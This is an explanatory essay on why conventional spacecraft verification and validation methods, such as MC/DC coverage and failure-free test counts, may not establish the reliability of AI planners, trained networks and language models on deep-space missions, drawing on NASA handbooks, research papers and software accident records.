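# Why conventional verification and validation may fall short for AI systems in deep-space missions

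## Spacecraft software testing, and what AI and deep space change

Engineers use verification and validation (V&V) to establish that a system is fit for use. On a spacecraft, V&V covers everything from the structure to the onboard software, and most of it happens on the ground before launch. Engineers developed these methods for hardware and for programs whose behaviour people specify line by line. The methods suit artificial intelligence (AI) less well. Some AI systems compute their own course of action from general goals, so nobody has specified in advance what the spacecraft will do in a given situation. Others learn their behaviour from data, and no line of code corresponds to a particular decision.

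Engineers have strong reasons to want such systems on missions to deep space, beyond the Earth and the Moon, because help from Earth arrives late or not at all. The same distance makes the systems harder to test and their mistakes harder to repair. Whether the old methods still work matters because V&V takes up so much of a project. In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Autonomous GNC Technology*, NASA (2021) estimated that V&V takes about 80 percent of the total time on a typical spacecraft project and design takes the other 20. The agency's engineers expected that autonomous guidance, navigation and control, the functions that steer a spacecraft, would need new V&V methods and tools before anyone could certify it for flight.

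### Verification, validation and the four methods

Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, expresses the distinction as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers run verification tests against the requirements in a controlled setting, with instruments attached so that they can analyse any failure. Validation tests check the product against the concept of operations, the document that describes how people will use the system, and involve typical users in realistic or simulated surroundings. Software can pass verification but fail validation if a requirement is itself mistaken.

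Engineers have four classic methods for showing that a product meets a requirement. Analysis uses mathematical models and simulation to predict how a design will perform, generally before it is built. It can also rest on the product's similarity to an older, proven one. Inspection means examining the product or its drawings and records. NASA's example is checking that a safety pin has the required red flag reading "Remove Before Flight". In a demonstration, someone operates the product to show that it can do a certain thing, without gathering detailed data. For example, a pilot might sit in a cockpit mock-up and reach for every control. A test also operates the product, but it requires controlled conditions and detailed measurements, and it uses the most resources of the four.

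NASA notes that tests yield data only at discrete points, so engineers have to infer what happens between them. That inference is usually safe for a bracket under load, since metal bends in a regular way. It is often safe for a conventional program too, because an engineer can read the code and see that two inputs take the same path through it. Reviewers can also supplement the tests by comparing lines of source code with the requirements. They can't do this with a trained neural network, because it is a file of numbers rather than readable instructions.

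### One requirement from specification to sign-off

A sample requirement from NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a topic in the agency's software engineering handbook, illustrates the ordinary procedure: if the mode is STANDBY and the status is ENABLED or ACTIVE, the software shall store the current time. With the three conditions labeled A, B and C, the decision is "A and (B or C)".

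Before any testing, the project records the requirement, agrees on what will count as meeting it and picks a verification method. NASA prefers a test for requirements of this kind and allows other methods only where a test is impossible. Engineers then write a step-by-step procedure and usually hold a review to confirm that people, equipment and software are ready.

The next matter is how many tests to run. Three conditions, each true or false, give 2³ = 8 combinations, and a team could simply run all eight. But the number doubles with every added condition, so that ten conditions already give 1,024. The usual way out is a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Under MC/DC the tests must enter and leave the code at every entry and exit point, and every decision must come out both ways. Each condition must also take both values, and the tests must show that it can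 change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. For *n* conditions, *n* + 1 tests can achieve this. Four suffice for the sample requirement:

| Test | A: mode is STANDBY | B: status is ENABLED | C: status is ACTIVE | Software stores the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

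Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

NASA requires 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for every safety-critical software component under rule SWE-219. The handbook page on the rule, *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software*, says the requirement is meant to protect against loss of crew or vehicle. It describes MC/DC as a compromise between testing each decision's outcomes and testing every combination of conditions. Airliner software has to meet the criterion too. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst of NASA and Veerhusen of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, reports that many developers in an industry survey thought the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

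Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss an error. Suppose a programmer writes the sample decision in the language C and forgets the parentheses. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or" in that language, the program computes "(A and B) or C" and stores the time whenever the status is ACTIVE, regardless of the mode. All four tests in the table still pass and still achieve 100 percent MC/DC of the faulty code. A test with A and B both false and C true would expose the mistake, but MC/DC only allows that test in place of test 2 and does not require it. MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the logic as written, not whether that logic is correct. NASA therefore tells developers to confirm both that the tests have reached the code and that the code meets the intent of the requirement.

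Numerical conditions need one more technique. If the software must set a warning above a temperature of 50.0, testers try a value just below the limit, one at the limit and one just above. Where a condition covers a range, they add a value from the middle. This takes few tests because the tester knows from the requirement and the code where behaviour should change. Nobody has set such limits in a trained network, so the tester does not know where to look for changes in its behaviour.

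When a result differs from the expected one, work on that item stops and the team files a discrepancy report. The fault may lie in the software or in the test procedure. If the team changes the software, it may have to plan and run the verification again. The "100 percent" requirement has exceptions in practice. If unit tests (tests of one small piece of software at a time) cannot reach some part of the logic, the developers list it, and the responsible technical authority can grant a waiver. According to NASA, projects commonly rely on the vendor's certification and track record for a commercial operating system such as VxWorks, because full MC/DC is hard to achieve.

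The results go into a traceability matrix, a table in which each row links a requirement to a piece of code, a test, and a result. NASA's sample matrix includes a row for a fault-recovery component with 95 percent coverage and a reference to a risk assessment. The certifying authority audits this evidence and approves the design for flight.

For a learned component, full code coverage reveals little about behaviour. The program that runs a neural network is mostly the same few loops of multiplication and addition, whatever its trained weights, so a handful of test inputs can exercise all of the code.

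### Which AI, and does it learn in flight?

Spacecraft have long acted without a human at the controls. *The Final Frontier* (Kothari, Liberis and Lane, 2020), a survey of deep learning in space, explains that on missions such as Rosetta, on-board control procedures start a predefined series of actions when a certain event occurs. This is automation, whereas NASA uses "autonomy" to mean achieving goals independently of external control, with or without AI. The AI systems flown or proposed for spacecraft differ considerably in ways that matter for testing.

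A model-based planner uses a model of the spacecraft written by people and involves no training. The model describes the craft's devices, their possible states and the effects of each command, and an algorithm searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goals. The best-known case is the Remote Agent, which NASA tried on its probe Deep Space 1 in 1999. It ran the probe for about two days, some 60 million miles from Earth. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe its three parts: a planner and scheduler turned general goals into detailed activities, an executive issued the commands, and a diagnosis component watched the hardware for faults. People can read such a model, but the program is hard to test because it can respond to many situations, and each can combine with many internal states that depend on everything that has happened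 so far. Menzies and Pecheur argue that a suite of scenario tests covers a small part of these combinations, and that testers can hardly tell how small. In their view, AI software is still software, so peer reviews and automated tests still apply to it, but it also needs other techniques.

Perception networks turn images or other sensor readings into a description, such as "cloud" or "safe ground". Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match a set of examples. In 2020, Kothari and colleagues cited CloudScout, a network for identifying cloud on board a satellite, and a rover system, not yet deployed at the time, that rated how navigable each patch of terrain was and used the ratings to plan a path. They also cited a network for estimating a spacecraft's position and orientation relative to another object, which was 98 percent accurate on its author's own dataset. Perception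 networks are usually evaluated with figures like this, which measure performance on images that resemble the dataset. The images a spacecraft takes at its destination may not closely resemble it.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by having a program try actions in a simulation and receive a numerical reward for good results. Over many trials, the program's weights shift to favour actions that bring higher rewards. Kothari and colleagues found only preliminary work on such controllers for spacecraft, using cold-gas thrusters to control motion along three axes and rotation about three. An error in such a controller has a more direct effect than a mislabelled picture, because the controller's output is the command to the thruster.

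Language-model assistants are the newest proposal for spacecraft. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to continue a given piece of text. Most often, the suggested role is to advise astronauts, for instance by answering questions about a procedure or an alarm. Both the input and the output can be any sentence, so testers have no list of permitted answers to check against.

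A trained system can be repeatable without being predictable, a distinction that discussions of AI often blur. A frozen network, whose weights no longer change after training, is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can therefore run repeatable tests on it, as they would on any other program. (Many language models give varying answers because they add a random draw when they pick each word, but the draw is a separate step that engineers can make repeatable.) These tests don't make the network's behavior in flight predictable, because the exact test inputs practically never recur there. Even two photographs of the same rock differ in thousands of pixels.

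If a system continues to learn in flight, its weights change after launch, so the ground tests were run on a different version from the one in use. NASA's handbook treats verification as something a project does once for a design, however many copies it builds, provided the design does not change. In-flight learning violates that condition. A project can avoid the problem by retraining on the ground, testing the result and sending up a new frozen version, much as it would a software patch, but the spacecraft must then wait for the update from Earth.

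NASA's own pages now use a second name for all of this. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition and leaves earlier documents as they were, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so readers will meet both terms. The technology has not changed either, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a report on how the agency is carrying out the order. An explanatory page that NASA first published in 2024 is now Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*

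### Deep space as a place to operate software

Radio signals travel at the speed of light and take about an hour to cover a billion kilometres. The ranges of travel time below for the planets come from Internet in Space's *Space Latency Calculator* and roughly match the planets' distances divided by that speed. The last row comes from Space.com's *1 light-day from Earth!*, about the day in November 2026 when Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach that distance.

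| Destination | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 53 minutes | 1.1 to 1.8 hours |
| Saturn | 66 to 89 minutes | 2.2 to 3.0 hours |
| Uranus | 2.5 to 2.9 hours | 5.0 to 5.8 hours |
| Neptune | 4.1 to 4.3 hours | 8.2 to 8.6 hours |
| Voyager 1 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

Because signals take time to reach Earth, controllers at the European Space Agency track both when an event happens at the spacecraft and when the signal from it arrives. The delay from Mars was over 13 minutes when ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* appeared, so a ten-minute manoeuvre would have ended before the first report of it arrived. Northwestern University's *Communications System*, an explainer about Deep Space 1, notes that engineers on Earth may know several remedies for a fault, but all of them may arrive too late to work. Operators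 of a satellite near Earth can plan to step in when something unexpected happens, whereas at Jupiter the onboard software has to cope alone for the first hour or more. Testers therefore have to check how the software handles problems that could be left to ground operators on a mission near Earth.

Sometimes there is no contact at all. About every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction, and the Sun's outer atmosphere interferes with radio signals. NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) explains that engineers stop sending commands because a spacecraft might act on a corrupted one, and gives that year's pause as 28 August to 7 September. The 2023 pause lasted two weeks (NASA JPL, *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, 2023). The January 2026 conjunction interrupted NASA's attempts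 to regain contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that studies the Martian atmosphere, and the agency could resume them only as Mars emerged from behind the Sun (NASA, 2026).

Many critical events happen only once. A lander gets one descent, and a probe braking into orbit has one chance to fire its engine at the right moment. There is no trial run at the destination and often little data from earlier visits. Future vehicles will fly close to unexplored bodies, where NASA expects unpredictable interactions between the vehicle and its surroundings. Such interactions are hard to simulate, and they are a bigger problem for learned components. Kothari and colleagues note that vision networks for docking and landing would need large banks of training images. For a moon that no spacecraft has seen up close, the first real close-up images come from the mission itself.

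Hardware beyond Earth orbit generally cannot be repaired, so designers include spares. Engineers can repair software by radio, though slowly, but spares help much less against software faults. Hardware fails through wear or outside damage, so a second unit will probably outlast the first, whereas a program fails because of an error in its design, and its copy contains the same error. Menzies and Pecheur make this point about AI software, with an exception for backups that use a different software design, such as the Space Shuttle's. By the same reasoning, two copies of one frozen network will make the same error on the same image.

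Radiation degrades electronics over years, and a single particle can also change a value in memory, which engineers call a single event upset. If that value is a weight in a frozen network, the network in flight is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. Hardened components resist such upsets, but Kothari and colleagues put them at half the speed of ordinary parts and many times the price. The RAD750 processor that their survey lists for the Mars 2020 rover runs at 200 MHz with 256 megabytes of working memory. Networks have to shrink to fit machines like that, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. NASA's handbook repeats the engineers' motto to test as you fly, and that applies here because the smaller network is strictly a different function from the original, so results from a workstation do not automatically hold for it.

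### A crew on board

A crew can fix a pump or overrule a computer without waiting for instructions from Earth. But failure has more serious consequences when people are on board, and the spacecraft must also meet the requirements of human rating, the process by which a space system is accepted for carrying people.

When a system involves operators, they also become part of what engineers have to test. NASA wants verification to represent them realistically, including their body size, skills, training, clothing and tools, and calls this human-in-the-loop testing. The evidence depends on who takes part. The handbook mentions demonstrations in which test pilots take a vehicle to the limits of its performance, which operational pilots would not normally be expected to do. Such a demonstration gives good evidence about the vehicle, but much less about an astronaut who last practised the task months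 earlier and now has an AI system's recommendation on the screen. That astronaut can follow bad advice or reject good advice, and may have to wait 45 minutes after sending a question to get an answer from the specialists who could settle the matter.

### Four properties to look for

How much engineers can learn from ground tests about an AI system in flight depends largely on whether they can predict and explain its behaviour, how it acts in off-nominal conditions (outside the planned ones), and whether they know its failure modes (the distinct ways it can fail).

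The Remote Agent shows how prediction can go wrong. After a year of extensive testing, it took control of Deep Space 1 and froze because of a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for one another forever. The deadlock arose from an unlikely coincidence of timing between two threads, or parallel strands of execution, inside the executive. According to Menzies and Pecheur, that timing had never occurred in testing. Controllers restarted the system two days later, and it met all its objectives. The episode shows that a year of test scenarios can miss a state that software reaches in its first days of flight. But the fault lay in the program's concurrency, and nothing in the account attributes it to the planning, so the episode is better evidence about complex software in general than about AI as such.

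Explanation matters most when people have to decide whether to trust an output. If a conventional program stops a rover because a slope exceeds a limit, engineers can look up the limit and judge whether it was sensible. If the network that rates terrain for the rover gives a patch of sand a low rating, they can retrieve the image and the rating, but the weights that connect the two are not a reason that anyone could check.

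Much of the Remote Agent was designed to handle off-nominal conditions. If a hardware fault blocked a plan and simple remedies failed, the planner was meant to compute a new plan that accounted for the spacecraft's lost capabilities. This is very useful far from Earth, but it multiplies the cases to test. Twenty devices that can each be working or broken give more than a million hardware states, and different goals and plans add further cases.

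Voyager 1 shows why it helps to know a spacecraft's failure modes. On 14 November 2026 its mission team learned that an antenna in Australia was receiving the probe's carrier signal, a radio wave, without any data on it. The engineers could infer that the transmitter worked and that one computer was still pointing the probe's antenna at Earth. They suspected a separate computer that formats the data, and they had traced a similar fault in 2023 to an onboard computer. Even so, NASA expected the diagnosis to take weeks or longer, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. The engineers could reason this way because each part of a machine from 1977 has a stated job, and its loss has a recognisable effect. A neural network's weights have no separate stated jobs, so engineers have to find its failure modes mostly by making it fail.

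## The theoretical case: what tests can establish about a learned system

Engineers can run only a limited number of tests on the ground, so they have to decide what the results allow them to conclude about flight. Critics argue that for AI they can conclude very little, citing missing specifications, misleading coverage figures, the number of states a program can reach, and the statistics of rare failures. These reasons don't all apply to the same software, since the argument about states concerns hand-written planners and the statistical argument applies to any program.

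### Nothing written to check against

A conventional requirement gives the tester an expected result for each input. Engineers train a network when nobody can write a rule that produces those results. For example, no one can define a boulder in terms of pixel values, so a team collects labelled images and lets the training find a rule. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that developers influence this rule only indirectly, through the training data, the choice of input features and the network's architecture, and mostly don't know what the rule is. The labels give a tester the right answer only for the labelled images.

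Autonomy makes requirements harder to write even for systems with no learned components. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) present the views of a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. They observe that people expect a human in charge to do something "reasonable", which engineers find very difficult to turn into requirements. One of their examples is a limit of one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. The limit is clear, but checking it on real roads would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time. For a conventional system, engineers would break the limit down into reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system. Leahy and colleagues think this procedure has to change for software that interprets its surroundings and makes its own plans. Requirements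 also cannot cover features of the environment that nobody anticipated.

The best reply is that a requirement can constrain what a network does without stating the rule it should follow. A team that can't define a boulder can still require the network to miss fewer than one in a thousand above a certain size, and count the misses on images where people have marked the boulders. It can also set limits that apply to every input, such as the maximum turn rate a controller may command. Pei and colleagues found errors without labels by giving the same input to several networks trained for the same task and treating disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The method cannot reveal an error that all the networks share.

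I find no contradiction between the argument and this reply.

The reply gives testers something to verify, but they have to estimate a rate instead of making a yes-or-no check. The quality of that estimate depends on how many images they test and where the images come from.

### Full coverage of the wrong thing

Pei and colleagues found that testers can learn little about a network from code coverage. For most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100 percent of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

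MC/DC, the criterion that NASA requires for safety-critical code, does no better. Each neuron passes its input through an activation function. If that function is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, the code has no if-then-else branch, and one test satisfies MC/DC, according to *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017). Another common function, ReLU, does create a branch, because it outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise returns the input unchanged. With 100 such neurons there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of branches, more than 10³⁰. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore calls full coverage trivial in the smooth case and intractable with ReLU. "Intractable" is a little strong, since MC/DC read strictly requires tests to take each branch both ways, not to cover every combination. But tests that did only this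 would leave nearly all the combinations unexamined.

Researchers responded by measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the neurons instead of the code. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Others adapted MC/DC. Their version, described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), requires tests to show that each neuron in one layer can independently affect each neuron in the next.

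These measures have a poor record as a guide to faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several of them with the number of faults that test sets exposed and rarely found a significant correlation. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment with an MC/DC-style measure on one image-recognition network, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images. Sets with more adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.54). One network is thin evidence, but *Quantitative Projection Coverage* offers a plausible reason to expect such measures to work poorly. A condition in hand-written code has a known meaning, such as "mode is STANDBY", whereas nobody can assign a meaning to a single neuron in advance. Researchers have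 not settled what counts as a coverage criterion, and a critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), concludes that one recent leading proposal does not qualify.

A more promising reply is to measure how well the tests cover the possible inputs. In *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kuhn recommends counting which combinations of conditions the tests include. Four yes-or-no conditions form six pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 24 combinations. In Kuhn's example, four tests include 19 of them, leaving five for the tester to look at next.

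Kuhn also applies the idea to networks that look for aircraft in satellite images. A network trained on 21,151 images of Southern California performed worse on images of Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did no worse on southern ones. Differences in coverage may explain this. The larger southern dataset lacked 12 percent of the paired feature values found in the northern one, while the northern dataset lacked only 2 percent of those in the southern one. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a similar shift in aviation, from coverage of code to coverage of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Someone has to list those conditions first, however, and the list is partly guesswork for a moon that no spacecraft has visited.

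### A planner's search space

A planner is hard to verify because it can produce so many plans. Brat and Jonsson's *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* discusses a rover control system that NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory were developing. Its planner had to find intricate solutions in very large state spaces, and Brat and Jonsson considered it "somewhat futile" to expect a verification tool to cover the same space. If a rover has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a tool that checked a million per second would need about three million years to check them all.

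Brat and Jonsson answer much of this argument themselves. A verification tool can examine one property at a time and ignore everything irrelevant to it. For example, to check that a rover never takes a picture with its camera unpowered, a tool may not need to distinguish between the rover's possible positions. Engineers can also search the planner's model for contradictions and gaps, verify the routines that manipulate plans, and check each module separately using stated assumptions about the others. Brat and Jonsson expected traditional tools to work without difficulty on the simpler hand-written programs that control wheels and other devices.

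Brat and Jonsson also describe a planner that people did accept, MAPGEN, which the ground team for the Mars Exploration Rovers used to prepare each day's plan. Validation was one of the critical obstacles to its adoption. Careful testing eventually satisfied the mission's requirements, but Brat and Jonsson still saw a need for a better process.

When teams can't test every case, they choose representative cases and bounding cases, which lie at the extremes. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, describes this as a way to gain confidence without claiming completeness. Bounding cases work well if the system behaves no worse between the extremes than at them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that engineers can't assume this of software, which tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations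 of events rather than under identifiable excess stress.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose that a component fails any one test with probability *p* and that the tests are independent. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p* and passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reach confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, a team needs enough tests to make a lucky run of passes unlikely:

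(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For *p* = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The 95 percent confidence means that a component with a true failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5 percent of the time.

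| Failure probability to rule out | Confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 45 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 95% | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 95% | about 3 billion |

At 95 percent confidence, the required number of tests is close to 3/*p*, so a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests. Any failures during testing raise the number. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its example, in the first row of the table, requires 45 trial runs if the controller never fails, 77 if it fails once, 105 if it fails twice and 132 if it fails three times.

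In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software on which lives depend. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. To meet it, a program that handles ten inputs per second would have to fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. At that rate, testing one copy of the system until it failed once would take around 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

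Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. With data from a real experiment, the trend for one program reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written versions and take a majority vote. This helps enormously if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. That result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on agreement between several networks, although the 27 programs were hand-written.

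### Does the statistical limit single out AI?

Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software. Airliners fly with such software even though nobody has shown by testing that its failure rate is as low as one in a billion. People accept it partly because of other evidence: the code is readable, the developers followed a strict process, and similar programs have worked before.

Littlewood and Strigini treat this other evidence as the basis for an observer's belief about a program before testing. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees the program run for *t* hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at only 50 percent. To draw a stronger conclusion from the same test, the observer must start with a stronger belief in the program's reliability, and that belief needs a scientific basis. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median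 time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe in the million hours before testing begins. Reviewers have less basis for such a belief about a learned component because they can't read the rule it has learned. Stated fairly, the statistical argument against AI is that reviewers must rely more heavily on tests for a network, and tests alone were already insufficient for conventional software.

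The limit is also less severe for some functions than the billion-to-one figure suggests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such a rate makes sense for a fleet, because it leaves about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A probe flies alone, and it may use a function such as choosing a landing spot only once. If its designers can accept a one in 1,000 chance that the function fails, they need 2,995 successful trials, which is realistic in simulation. Butler and Finelli make a related exception for software that runs rarely but can be tested quickly. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would take 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise concludes that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical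 in every case.

Another advantage of a small, well-defined function is that engineers may be able to determine part of its behaviour by proof. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give the example of a simple monitor in which a single proof step covers 99.43 percent of expected inputs. Engineers can then sample all their tests from the remaining 0.57 percent, where each test is 176 times as informative as one drawn from the full range.

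Freezing the network also helps, because engineers can reproduce any failure they find, but it does not reduce the number of tests required. Retraining after a failure creates a new version, and its test count restarts at zero unless the team can justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

### Tests drawn from the wrong place

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and come from real operating conditions. Both assumptions are weak for a first visit to a new place.

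The independence assumption first fails when tests are counted. A camera might take 3,000 pictures during one simulated descent, but neighbouring frames show almost the same ground under the same light, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that successive decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor are only approximately independent, "at best". They also found that when a log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards, analysts can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it even when they try to be cautious.

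The second assumption is a bigger problem. A landing network might fail on half of all images with long shadows and on no others. If one test image in 10,000 has long shadows, the network has an 86 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If 40 percent of the images at the real landing site have long shadows, it will fail on one image in five. The arithmetic behind the 2,995 tests was correct, but it applied only to the mix of images used in testing.

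A language model's measured reliability also depends on what its users ask. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine of every ten tasks a user brought were of the first kind, the model would average about 87 percent for that user. With the reverse mix, it would average about 59 percent. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the original evaluation, because nobody had measured what users actually ask.

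Developers of road vehicles and airliners can at least collect data about operating conditions, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that even their existing test cases often do not follow the distribution that the system will meet. Ray and Thakkar's method also needs a known or estimated distribution. For an unexplored body, the team has to estimate one from telescopes, distant flybys and comparisons with other worlds, and more tests drawn from a mistaken estimate will not correct it. Faster computers don't remove the problem either. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they now questioned whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result could be trusted.

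### Three positions

Some engineers would argue that existing methods suffice for AI with a narrow job, known operating conditions and tolerable errors. Brat and Jonsson's confidence in ordinary tools for simple controllers and Ashmore's case for quantification each support part of this position, but neither work was about trained networks. The position is most convincing for systems such as a frozen network that discards cloudy pictures on a satellite near Earth, where the inputs are familiar and a mistake loses only a picture. It becomes harder to defend as conditions become less familiar, because designers are then relying on what they expect rather than what they have measured.

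A second group, which includes Leahy and colleagues as well as Lin and Logsdon, wants new kinds of evidence. In their poster *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon, two interns at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, consider complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical and propose combining formal methods, benchmarks, tests and safeguards that operate during flight. Hobbs, Bissonnette and Mangel (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, arrange a similar combination in sequence, from simulation through tests with real processors and hardware to monitoring in flight. Adding layers addresses the concern that no single method is enough, but the layers can share a mistake. If the simulator and the flight monitor are both based on the same wrong assumption about the terrain, their agreement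 adds little evidence.

The most cautious position is to keep AI out of safety-critical functions for now. Littlewood and Strigini come closest to it, although they were discussing complex software in general. They concluded that if nobody can validate an extreme reliability requirement, people must either deploy the system with limited confidence, openly relax the requirement, or not deploy the system. In 2011 they called the idea of one numerical limit for all software absurd, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect.

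Leaving AI out also has risks. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where people are already prone to failure and a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the danger. In deep space, the comparison depends on what else could do the job in time. If a spacecraft near Jupiter can safely wait two hours for instructions, its designers have little reason to accept an unproven network. A lander seconds from touchdown cannot wait, so its designers have to compare the network with any simpler onboard program they could build.

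## Accident records: how conventional flight software has failed

Whether designers should trust a network or a simpler program with a landing depends partly on how reliable the simpler programs have been. Most of the public evidence comes from accidents and near misses, because agencies investigate these in detail.

### What went wrong in 55 incidents

*Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) sorts 47 software incidents from 1962 to 2021 by how the software failed. Two NASA teams spent two years searching publications, mission archives and aviation reports, and included every well-documented case they found in which software behaved unexpectedly and different software might have changed the outcome. Just over half of the incidents involved spacecraft, most of the rest involved launch vehicles and aircraft, and six were well-known medical and commercial failures.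 Prokop's later paper, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, extends the list to 55 incidents through 2023.

| | 47 incidents, to 2021 | 55 incidents, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Software produced wrong output | 41 (87%) | 47 (85%) |
| Software produced no output | 6 (13%) | 8 (15%) |
| Extra code could have prevented the failure | 17 (36%) | 22 (40%) |
| Engineers could not reasonably have foreseen it | 9 (19%) | 9 (16%) |
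| A reboot would have cleared it | 4 (9%) | 4 (7%) |

These counts come from the lists of individual incidents. The first study's abstract gives 30 percent for missing code, but the study's list supports the higher figure.

In most incidents the computer kept running but did the wrong thing, which is harder to detect than a crash. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped responding, but recognising a wrong command requires some independent idea of the right one. Restarting rarely helps. Of the 41 wrong-output cases in the first study, Prokop thought a reboot would have cleared only one, a Patriot missile battery whose timing error had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running. Sometimes restarts contributed to the failure. DART, a NASA spacecraft that attempted an autonomous rendezvous in 2005, repeatedly reset its navigation but carried over the same satellite-positioning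 data each time, and it used up its propellant on continual course corrections.

The figure for missing code matters most for testing. Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because a jolt from its unfolding legs registered as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines. The programmers had meant the software to ignore such early signals but did not implement that logic correctly. Even full MC/DC can't reveal an omission like this. NASA's *Understanding Risk, Artificial Intelligence, and Improving Software Quality*, which summarises the study, suggests that even fully tested software can still contain this kind of error.

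Only ten of the 55 incidents came from ordinary programming mistakes, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) describes a similar pattern in the autonomous software that ran the Earth Observing One satellite for over a dozen years. Most of the anomalies were systems engineering issues that showed up in the software.

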